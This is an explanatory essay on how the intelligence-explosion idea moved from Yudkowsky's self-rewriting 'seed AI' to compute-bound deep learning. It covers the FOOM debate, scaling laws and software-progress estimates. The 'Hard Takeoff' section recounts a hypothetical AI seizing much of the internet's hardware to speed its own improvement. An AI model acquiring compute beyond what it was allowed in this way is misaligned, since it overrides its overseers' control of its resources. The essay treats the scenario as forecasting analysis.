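# How the intelligence explosion was recast around compute and automated AI research

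## What was a self-rewriting AI, and how are AI systems built instead?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first such machine to be extremely expensive and to contain a vast artificial neural network that learns from experience.

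In the best-known version of the intelligence explosion in the 2000s, a single program would read and rewrite its own source code, becoming better at rewriting with each pass. Developers now build AI systems by deep learning, which takes a great deal of computing power and produces systems that no programmer writes line by line. Analysts have since revised the idea so that AI systems do the work of AI researchers, though limited computing power, limited data and slow experiments could hold back progress. Whether such a loop would speed up or stall depends a good deal on how today's systems differ from the self-rewriting program.

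### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, coined the term "seed AI" for the self-rewriting program. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a chapter printed in 2007, defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is any loop in which an improvement to AI makes the next improvement easier to find. Programmers would first build a crude but complete mind out of many interlocking parts, and that mind would then use whatever intelligence it had to keep building itself.

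Yudkowsky's central distinction is between weak and strong self-improvement. Any process of improvement has an improver and a stock of things it works on. Evolution worked on the genes of early humans, and human brains have worked on a growing pool of knowledge. In both cases, gains in the stock made further gains easier and progress accelerated, but the improver stayed roughly the same. The brain's design, for example, changed little over fifty thousand years of culture. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, a gain in the stock directly raises the improver's intelligence, as it would if the stock were the improver's own code. From this, Yudkowsky cautiously concluded that a seed AI, which would begin with very little intelligence, might at first improve more slowly than human culture grew and might later improve faster.

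The chapter lays out four stages in an AI's understanding of its own code:

1. The AI makes code run faster without changing the method, as an optimising compiler does when it translates a programmer's text into machine instructions.
2. The AI exchanges one method for another that serves the same purpose. It would grasp, for example, what two different ways of storing a list have in common.
3. The AI connects measures of its own thinking, such as how quickly it retrieves a useful concept, to particular algorithms. It can now invent and test new ones, though they need not be any good.
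4. The AI understands how its source code gives rise to its intelligence as a whole, and can add a new mental process that contributes to it.

Human programmers would make most of the improvements for much of this climb. A compiler soon runs out of improvements it can make. A program that searches blindly can find more, but it needs exponentially more computing power for each further improvement of the same size. Only a far more capable system would make changes that opened up new kinds of change. Yudkowsky compared these changes to a row of dominoes, which keeps falling only if each domino is placed to knock over the next. He wrote that nobody knew where that point lay or how fast progress would be beyond it. He thought an AI might become a better programmer than humans before it matched their general ability, because its designers could give it a sense for code like the one people have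 for shapes and colours.

### "Hard Takeoff" and its two equations

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the matter with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In this debate, takeoff means the passage from an AI with limited effects to one that far surpasses humans. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", posted on December 1 and 2, Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would take weeks or hours.

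Suppose someone gives an AI the ordinary programming problem of writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and work on its next problem with a better memory.

Yudkowsky explained what such a loop does to growth with a bond. A bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money. After three years the owner has received $30. If y is the total received, t the time and m the yearly payment, then

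y = mt

and a graph of y is a straight line. Past payments have no effect on the next one. Now let the owner spend every payment on more bonds. The amount that arrives next depends on the amount already there, so the rate of growth, written dy/dt, is proportional to y itself:

dy/dt = my

Here m is now an interest rate, and a holding that starts at one unit grows as y = e^(mt), which is compound interest. If the bond cost $100, and so pays 10 per cent, an owner who spends the interest has received $100 in interest after ten years and still has the bond, while one who reinvests it continuously has about $272.

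This equation by itself gives steady exponential growth at rate m, which may be slow, rather than an explosion. What a loop does depends on how much improvement each level of ability yields. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gets back only the logarithm of w. Its improvement nearly stops after the first round. With w = 1,000, the first round returns 6.908. Adding that to the work raises the second return to only 6.915, and a third round raises it by less than a hundred-thousandth. At the other extreme is dy/dt = e^y, where y passes every limit in a finite time. Yudkowsky mentioned that equation in "Hard Takeoff" but said he did not mean it literally, and he did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving equations of this kind.

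Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to fizzle or to explode, with hardly anything between, because its improvements would feed back into the process that produced them. Evolution, pushing steadily, had improved brains at a roughly constant or slightly rising pace, and brains that stayed the same had then produced knowledge at an exponential pace. A seed AI would use the knowledge it produced to improve its own brain. With such feedback, small differences matter a great deal. In a nuclear reactor, for example, a chain reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones and grows if it leads to 1.0006. Compilers and EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified some of its own rules of thumb, had both improved themselves a little and then stopped. For an AI to do better than that and still advance at a pace people would find comfortable, diminishing returns would have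 to cancel the feedback almost exactly at every stage. Yudkowsky called this the soft-takeoff keyhole and thought an AI was very unlikely to pass through it.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because whether the keyhole is narrow depends on the shape of the returns, which nobody had measured. Yudkowsky also conceded that insightful design might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. His 2013 report calls the middle case "intelligence combustion" and offers the world economy as a precedent. The economy is full of clever people who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades without collapsing or blowing up. Yudkowsky tentatively attributed this view to Hanson.

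In the debate, Hanson gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It never became radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson argued that this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky answered that cases like this lack the feedback that matters, since no one on Engelbart's team could rewrite the low-level workings of their own brain.

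### What the picture took for granted

A seed AI must understand the purpose, syntax and architecture of its own program and be able to overhaul it, according to the *Seed AI* entry by prhodes, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research. This requirement and the four stages above both rest on the assumption that the causes of intelligence lie in code that a good enough programmer could follow.

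A takeoff in weeks or hours also needs trials that are quick and use few resources. The AI that improves its memory algorithm writes the new version, installs it and carries on. The scarce input is insight, which for Yudkowsky meant knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. In 2008, he thought AI research was stuck because people lacked such insight.

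Hardware, by contrast, seemed to be available already. A hardware overhang is existing computing power that an AI could use immediately. Yudkowsky pointed to the poorly secured computers on the internet, and to processors that run steps millions of times faster than neurons fire. In a comment during the debate, he guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability. He called this an eyeball estimate with no real numbers behind it.

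He still thought computing power mattered. The 2002 chapter estimates that a human brain has vastly more raw computing power than any supercomputer of the day. It also suggests that a project with an important result might conceivably raise enough money to give its AI hundreds of times as much computing power. "Hard Takeoff" describes a similar case, in which an AI running on a thousand processors has fifty years of planned improvements ahead of it and then takes over a large part of the internet. Even if ten thousand times the hardware made it only ten times faster, the fifty years of work would take five, and each later improvement to the code would also run on the larger system. In these accounts, an AI mostly acquires its extra computing power all at once. The explosion in the 2013 report likewise does not require building chip factories first.

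### How a deep-learning system is made

The program that creates a modern language model can be very short. *microgpt*, a guide that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in early 2026, fits everything needed to train and run a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, into 200 lines of Python. Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency". Achieving that efficiency is a large engineering job, since a big model has to train on thousands of chips at once, but the method is the same.

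It works as follows. The program sets up a neural network, which is a very long formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. At the start these are random. The program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If the true next token had probability p, the error, or loss, is L = −log p, which is small when p is close to 1. Calculus then shows how the loss would change if any given weight w went up slightly, and the program moves that weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

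w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this over the whole collection of text, which for a large model means trillions of tokens. Developers usually follow it with further training on selected examples and on tasks that reward good answers.

The model's abilities end up in its weights, and no one wrote those. Someone who opens the file finds billions of numbers, with no labelled section for memory or planning. Rewriting the 200 lines would do nothing to a model that already exists. To learn whether a change to the program helps, somebody has to train a new model with it, a point that critics of seed AI have pressed hard. (Some present-day agents do edit their own code, but this is mostly the software around the weights.)

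Training is expensive because it takes so much arithmetic. Computing power, which the field calls compute, is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its prediction. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic, bringing the total to about six FLOP per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

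Denain and Wu (2026) convert such a figure into a dollar cost in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. They divide the FLOP by the speed the chips actually reach, which is well below their peak, and multiply the resulting chip-hours by the rental price. Their standard chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If it reaches a quarter of that and rents for $2 an hour, both within the ranges they assume, the example takes 6.7 million chip-hours, or four weeks on ten thousand chips, and costs about $13.5 million. The largest runs have grown far faster than chips have improved. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern.

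### Three uses of compute

Training compute here means the compute used to train a final model. Before training it, researchers use experimental compute to test ideas, many of which fail, on smaller models. Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model.

Experiments account for much of the cost of developing an AI model. Before a large training run, labs pay for what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs" to check that a new design works. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6 per cent of it went to the final runs of models it released. The equivalent shares were 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. At a much smaller scale, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) uses a lab's own logs to trace the compute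 used to develop the speech model Moshi. Designing the network and tuning its settings took 71 per cent of the compute, and training the final models took less than 4 per cent.

These shares are less precise than they look. The company figures measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments' share of the computation is probably lower than their share of the spending. The remainder also includes work such as generating artificial training data. Still, all four cases show the same pattern, despite their differences in size and purpose.

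For inference, a company can copy the finished weights onto as many chips as it can get, and every copy has the full abilities of the original. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and reports that the company divided its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Most of that inference served customers. If the copies do research instead, inference compute becomes an input to AI progress, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts it separately, alongside human researchers and experimental compute. The paper found no data on inference compute's share of research spending.

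The table sets seed AI, as Yudkowsky imagined it, beside deep learning as companies practise it.

| | Seed AI | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The source code of the mind itself | The training program, the data or the size of the model; a new run then produces new weights |
| Who changes it | Programmers at first, later the AI | Researchers and engineers, with growing help from AI systems |
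| Cost of a trial | Little, on hardware already at hand | Chip time for many experiments, then a final run that costs millions of dollars or far more |
| Speed | Fast enough for a takeoff in weeks or hours | Hours to weeks for an experiment, weeks to months for a large final run |

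## Why did the success of scale count against self-rewriting AI?

A seed AI was supposed to improve itself through insight, using hardware that already existed. But in the 2010s AI advanced largely because researchers gave fairly old learning methods far more computing power. The deep-learning boom began with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of how the two men's predictions turned out ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff), argues that AlexNet mattered more for its code, which ran on graphics chips, than for any particular algorithm. That code let AlexNet's creators train a much larger network than they otherwise could have, in about a week.

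### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, and it pleases the researcher. Later it stops helping and even gets in the way, and the breakthrough comes from more general methods that use much more computation. Sutton names two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows: search, in which a program tries many possibilities, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to examples or experience.

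In chess, the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. They complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, in programs that had learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, statistical programs that did more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, earlier methods looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or image features designed by researchers. Modern networks have dropped all of these and keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as that a pattern means the same thing wherever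 it appears in a picture.

Sutton's explanation is the falling cost of computing. Over the few years of a typical research project, the available computing power looks roughly fixed, so adding human knowledge seems to be the only way to do better. Vastly more computing power becomes available soon afterward, but by then the built-in knowledge has often made the program too complicated to benefit from it.

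Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in compute. The 2023 review reports that the compute going into machine-learning runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, which is an increase of about 65,000 times over eight years. If a dollar had bought twice as much computing every two years, falling prices alone would have given a factor of 16. Most of the rest must have come from developers paying for more chips and running them for longer.

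Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, objected in informal notes that Sutton's claim is too vague to guide anyone. Sutton says that general methods "ultimately" win, which could mean in five years or in a hundred. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, examined about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge. One feature, which was critical in the second game of the match, gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might soon capture another. Nielsen guessed that a purely self-taught program running on 1997 hardware would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

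Built-in knowledge also still works better than scale alone in parts of physics. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which calculates how particles such as quarks behave by placing space and time on a grid. Cranmer said ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless there but works once researchers build in the problem's symmetries, the changes that leave the physics the same. A network without them seems to need far more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics.

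General intelligence looks like such a subject, so the exceptions do little to support the original plan for a seed AI, in which programmers would have built their own theory of thinking into the design. Sutton advises against this because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and recommends building in only the methods that can discover those contents. His advice is for human designers, so it leaves open whether an AI could find better learning methods than people have, and Sutton wanted systems that could make discoveries for themselves.

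### Scaling laws

A year after Sutton's essay, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on the benefit of scale for language models. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) they trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and compared their loss, the measure of error described earlier. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. When the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, Kaplan and colleagues found, the loss L falls with training compute C roughly as

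L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. The shape of the network, such as how many layers it had for a given number of weights, made little difference within a wide range.

The small exponent means slow gains. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21 per cent, and halving it takes about a million times the compute (2^20). After the $13.5 million training run discussed earlier, cutting the loss by another 11 per cent would take a $135 million run at the same prices and efficiency, and the next 11 per cent cut would take a $1.35 billion run.

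A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent. Cutting the loss by 11 per cent, to 1.78, raises that probability to about 17 per cent.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected part of this picture in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on size, so that a tenfold increase made the model about 5.5 times larger and the text only 1.8 times longer. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. One of their fitted formulas was

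L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is error that no amount of scale removes, since nobody can predict every word of a text.

They tested the advice on a new model, Chinchilla, which used about as much training compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which removes nearly a fifth of the error above the floor of 1.69. Chinchilla also did better across a wide range of tests. So an idea could still improve a model without extra compute for the final run, though finding this one had taken hundreds of training runs.

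### The argument against a takeoff by insight

Critics of seed AI combined these facts into an argument, which one of them set out at length on a forum for AI safety research in 2023. In outline it runs:

1. The abilities of a deep-learning system sit in its weights, which nobody can edit as a programmer edits code.
2. A much better system therefore needs a new training run, which is costly and slow.
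3. Each further unit of compute buys a smaller gain than the last.
4. So a clever program cannot leap far ahead by thinking alone.

In the 2023 version, the critic accepted that AI systems would probably help build their successors, but argued that each round would need so much money and hardware that a sudden jump was unlikely. The critic thought that people who had expected a hard takeoff because of seed AI should have become less confident, and was puzzled that many had not.

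A reader had raised the core of this objection in a 2008 comment on "Hard Takeoff", four years before AlexNet. The reader expected a working AI's code to be short and already well optimised by its human programmers, while the mind itself would consist of a vast number of coefficients and connections produced by learning. An AI might have little success reorganising such a network, because each improvement would make it more complex, perhaps faster than the AI's ability to understand it grew. The reader still thought a hard takeoff was possible, since the AI might build a better successor even if it failed to improve itself.

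The claim about weights still largely holds for deep learning, and Yudkowsky's four stages of self-understanding have no counterpart in how developers improve models today. But the claim rules out less self-improvement than it seems to. A defender of the older argument replied to the 2023 critic that the weights resemble the machine instructions a compiler produces, which programmers do not edit by hand either. In this analogy, the source code is the programs that define the network, collect its data, train it and put it to use, and an AI can work on all of these. Another reader had made a similar point in 2008, that if an AI can write a better AI, it makes no difference whether the result counts as the same AI.

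An AI that finds a better way to train networks does not become more capable until somebody trains a new model, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's example of the memory algorithm benefits from its improvement immediately.

The cost of training is the strongest part of the case against self-rewriting AI, and it still holds almost entirely. Nearly every way of making a model much better involves running experiments on chips as well as thinking. Better methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability, and some improvements, such as a short round of extra training or better software around the model, don't require training a new model from scratch. But a takeoff within hours on whatever hardware is at hand no longer fits the way developers make AI systems.

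Scaling laws show diminishing returns in loss, but loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a small fall in it can accompany a large gain in a particular ability. Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy. If a task takes a hundred steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete the task about 13 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed about 37 per cent of the time. Research involves many long tasks, so the abilities that matter for an intelligence explosion could improve much faster than loss does.

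A scaling law also describes one way of training, and an AI doing research would be trying to find a better one. Yudkowsky had offered human evolution as a precedent in "Hard Takeoff". Human brains are about three times as large as those of a typical primate of our size, and natural selection improved their design as they grew. On this view, human intelligence did not require an exponential increase in processing power. Yudkowsky admitted such comparisons are risky, because the human advantage might come mostly from a rearrangement of parts.

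The 2023 critic had a deeper reason for pessimism. The difficulty of many problems grows much faster than their size, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that no algorithm avoids this. For example, no method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items can beat a known limit. If intelligence is the ability to solve such problems, it might always grow more slowly than the compute behind it. But the existence of a limit doesn't show how close present systems are to it. People learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a large model reads, which suggests that there is still much room for improvement. An AI could improve a lot through large one-off gains before any such limit stopped it.

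### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, was an apparent counterexample to the conclusion that a program cannot leap ahead by thinking alone. It started with the rules of Go and no human games, and it became superhuman after three days of playing against itself.

It learned through a loop. Given a position, a single neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search then explored the most promising lines and usually found a better move than the network's initial suggestion. After the games, the program adjusted the network's weights to bring its suggestions closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The next round of search started from a better network. The program that did the training never changed, so this was not self-improvement in the sense of "Hard Takeoff".

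In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky took the result as evidence for a fast takeoff. Hanson had argued that AI would need a great deal of accumulated human knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero played better by doing without centuries of knowledge about Go. In about two years, computers had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky concluded that progress could look like a foom even without self-improvement, and admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and would have lost a bet against such rapid progress.

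Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to improve quickly without much built-in knowledge. Go also suits a program that learns by itself, because the rules contain all the information it needs and every game ends with an exact result that can be determined without human judgment. Few problems outside games have these features. The three-day training time is also a little misleading, because DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in that time. Two people playing nonstop at an hour a game would need about 560 years to play that many.

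Still, this comes close to a program making a rapid, large advance by thinking alone, and it shows that the critics' conclusion is too broad. When a program can generate its own practice and check its own results, large amounts of compute can quickly replace a great deal of human experience. It was also a success for search and learning, as one would expect from Sutton's lesson.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

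By September 2021, when large language models could write fluent text on almost any subject, Yudkowsky had revised part of his view. In a chat that MIRI published, he said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed to begin generalising, and by how quickly such systems improved with more compute. He could now imagine developers scaling an AI to human level or somewhat beyond without any recursive self-improvement. He therefore found it more plausible that AI might stay for a while at an interesting level short of superintelligence before a foom began, though he was not sure that this would help anyone.

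In a written conversation that month, which they later published, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on whether the early writings had put too much weight on self-improvement. Yudkowsky answered that he had always meant self-improvement as the way an AI would go much further once it was capable enough, not as the way AI would reach human-level generality. He said that putting ten thousand of Google's AI chips to work on a problem had turned out to be another way to get powerful abilities, and that it came first. He described his mistake as focusing on the most interesting way for AI to improve, and on his best argument against Hanson, while overlooking a more boring way. Ngo replied that the old argument had depended on the unstated and, as it turned out, wrong premise that nothing else would come along and make it less relevant.

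Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), defend much the same position as Yudkowsky. Nate Soares of MIRI recalls that seed AI was Yudkowsky's leading guess before deep learning took off. When nothing in AI worked well, he says, it was reasonable to think that someone would have to understand intelligence before building it, and could then write a small, clean program to carry on the work. Researchers instead found brute-force methods that worked without much understanding. Soares thinks this does not affect the main claim, that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself far beyond humans. He concedes that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go.

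The record only partly supports this defence. "Hard Takeoff" did call self-improvement one factor among several, and it placed the real explosion at the point where an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. But seed AI was also a practical goal. The 2023 review notes that in 2006 the Singularity Institute was asking for money on its website to build one.

### A surprise for both sides

Yudkowsky has said that events turned out further from Hanson's view than his own view was. On that reading, Hanson is at the slow end of a single spectrum and deep learning is beyond the fast end. Others who have revisited the debate think the success of scaling contradicted both men in different ways, and the details favour their view.

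Yudkowsky wrongly expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware for AI progress. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which fairly describes the following decade. Yudkowsky had also expected AI systems to differ so much that one system's improvements would not transfer to the others. Instead, most of the field settled on one kind of network, the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. This is evidence against a single program getting far ahead of the rest of the world in private.

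Hanson's worst error concerned Cyc, a project that has spent decades entering facts about the world by hand as logical statements. He thought it promising and predicted that AIs that could use Cyc would arrive well before ones that could read ordinary human writing. Language models can read ordinary writing without Cyc. He also expected general ability to come from many specialised parts, but one large network turned out to do the work of many such parts.

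Whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right about the value of human knowledge is harder to settle. AlphaGo Zero learned without it, but GPT-4, a far more general system, learned from a large share of everything people have written, which is closer to what Hanson had in mind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slight lead overall, though that result depends a good deal on how much weight each of these cases gets.

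Yudkowsky told Ngo that AI's recent dependence on huge amounts of compute came from the limits of the researchers rather than from a basic fact about computer science. If he was right, people rely on scale because they do not understand intelligence, and an AI that understood it better might need far less compute. The record of the 2010s cannot refute this, because humans did all the research, but it does show that human insight achieved very little in AI during those years without large increases in computing power.

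## How much AI progress comes from ideas rather than computing power?

Several groups have measured how much better methods contribute to AI progress, and found that they contribute more than a strong reading of the bitter lesson implies. On that reading, which Sutton did not defend, ideas hardly matter and AI improves about as fast as developers can add computing power. If that were so, AI systems that took over the work of researchers would speed up progress very little.

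### Measuring software progress

Software progress means better algorithms, data and methods that give the same AI performance for less compute. Researchers measure it by tracking how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a certain test score took 10^22 FLOP with last year's methods and takes 4 × 10^21 with this year's, software has become 2.5 times as efficient. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency, so a developer who also uses ten times as much physical compute has 25 times the effective compute.

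Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than the company's earlier GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, although both used about the same amount of training compute. The comparison suggests that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

The early measurements come from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved about 11-fold in that time. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) later estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4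 to 25 months.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) used data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula relating a model's error to its size, amount of training text and date. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about ten million-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, software therefore supplied more than a third of the combined increase.

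The formula assumed that all developers had equally good software at any time, which Ho now calls clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the formula may attribute the effect of better methods to compute, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that the true rate of software progress could be as much as nine times slower.

### Cheaper answers and longer tasks

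Better software also makes finished models cheaper to run, which matters if many copies of a model are to do research. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. For frontier models, this price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because chips got cheaper and sellers competed. The paper controls for competition by comparing only open models, then divides out the fall in hardware prices. It attributes the remaining fall, a factor of about 3 each year, to better algorithms.

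Economists often express such rates in log points. A rate of g log points a year multiplies efficiency by e^g each year, and rates in this form can be added when their effects multiply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages four estimates, giving half the weight to the one from inference prices, and gets 0.92 log points a year. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 (e^0.92) each year, and the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months. Researchers use rates like this to estimate whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself.

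Another approach, used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is to measure the length of the tasks AI can complete. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, while training compute also grew rapidly.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) separates the effects of ideas and computing power by comparing models of different sizes built with the same methods, using two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. Frontier training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, which at that rate would have roughly doubled the horizon annually, but the horizon more than tripled.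 Whitfill and colleagues attribute the difference to software and estimate that software efficiency rose about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 37.

Tadepalli turns this estimate into a share. In log points, software efficiency grew by 1.27 a year and compute by ln 4.5, or 1.50. The share of time-horizon growth that came from software is then

1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50) = 0.46

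or 46 per cent. The interval around Whitfill and colleagues' estimate gives anything from 31 to 71 per cent. Using Ho and colleagues' rate for language models instead gives 40 per cent, and a separate index of AI capabilities gives 52. Even the low end is far too large for the strong reading of the bitter lesson.

### Which ideas produced the gains

A yearly rate does not show which inventions lie behind it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components were:

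- the activation function, which each artificial neuron applies to its input
- the positional encoding, which tells the network where each token stands in the text
- normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers to keep training stable
- the learning-rate schedule, which changes the step size during training
- the optimiser, the rule that turns calculated corrections into changes in the weights

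Most of these changes saved little compute, and none saved as much as half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, gives an expected improvement of 21.7-fold, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three things they had not tested: better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. This raised the total to only about 76-fold, which left a gap of about 290-fold.

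Larger training runs explained most of the gap. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it, which takes more compute.

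The reason is that the transformer's loss falls along a steeper curve. Suppose that with compute C the loss above the floor is aC^(−α) for the LSTM and bC^(−β) for the transformer, where β is larger than α. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, the transformer needs less compute by a factor of

(a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The saving grows with C because β is the larger exponent. If the two exponents were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

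The other large gain that depended on scale came from Hoffmann and colleagues' correction of Kaplan's advice on model size and training text. The two recipes give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but their results diverge for larger models. By contrast, modern and early transformers improved with scale at nearly the same rate, so the many refinements after 2017 gave a roughly constant saving.

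Extending the curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues obtained these gains over an LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

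This is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain. The remaining factor might come from better data, many small untested innovations or errors in the curves. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer makes up 72 per cent of the explained gain, and the two changes that depend on scale together make up 88 per cent.

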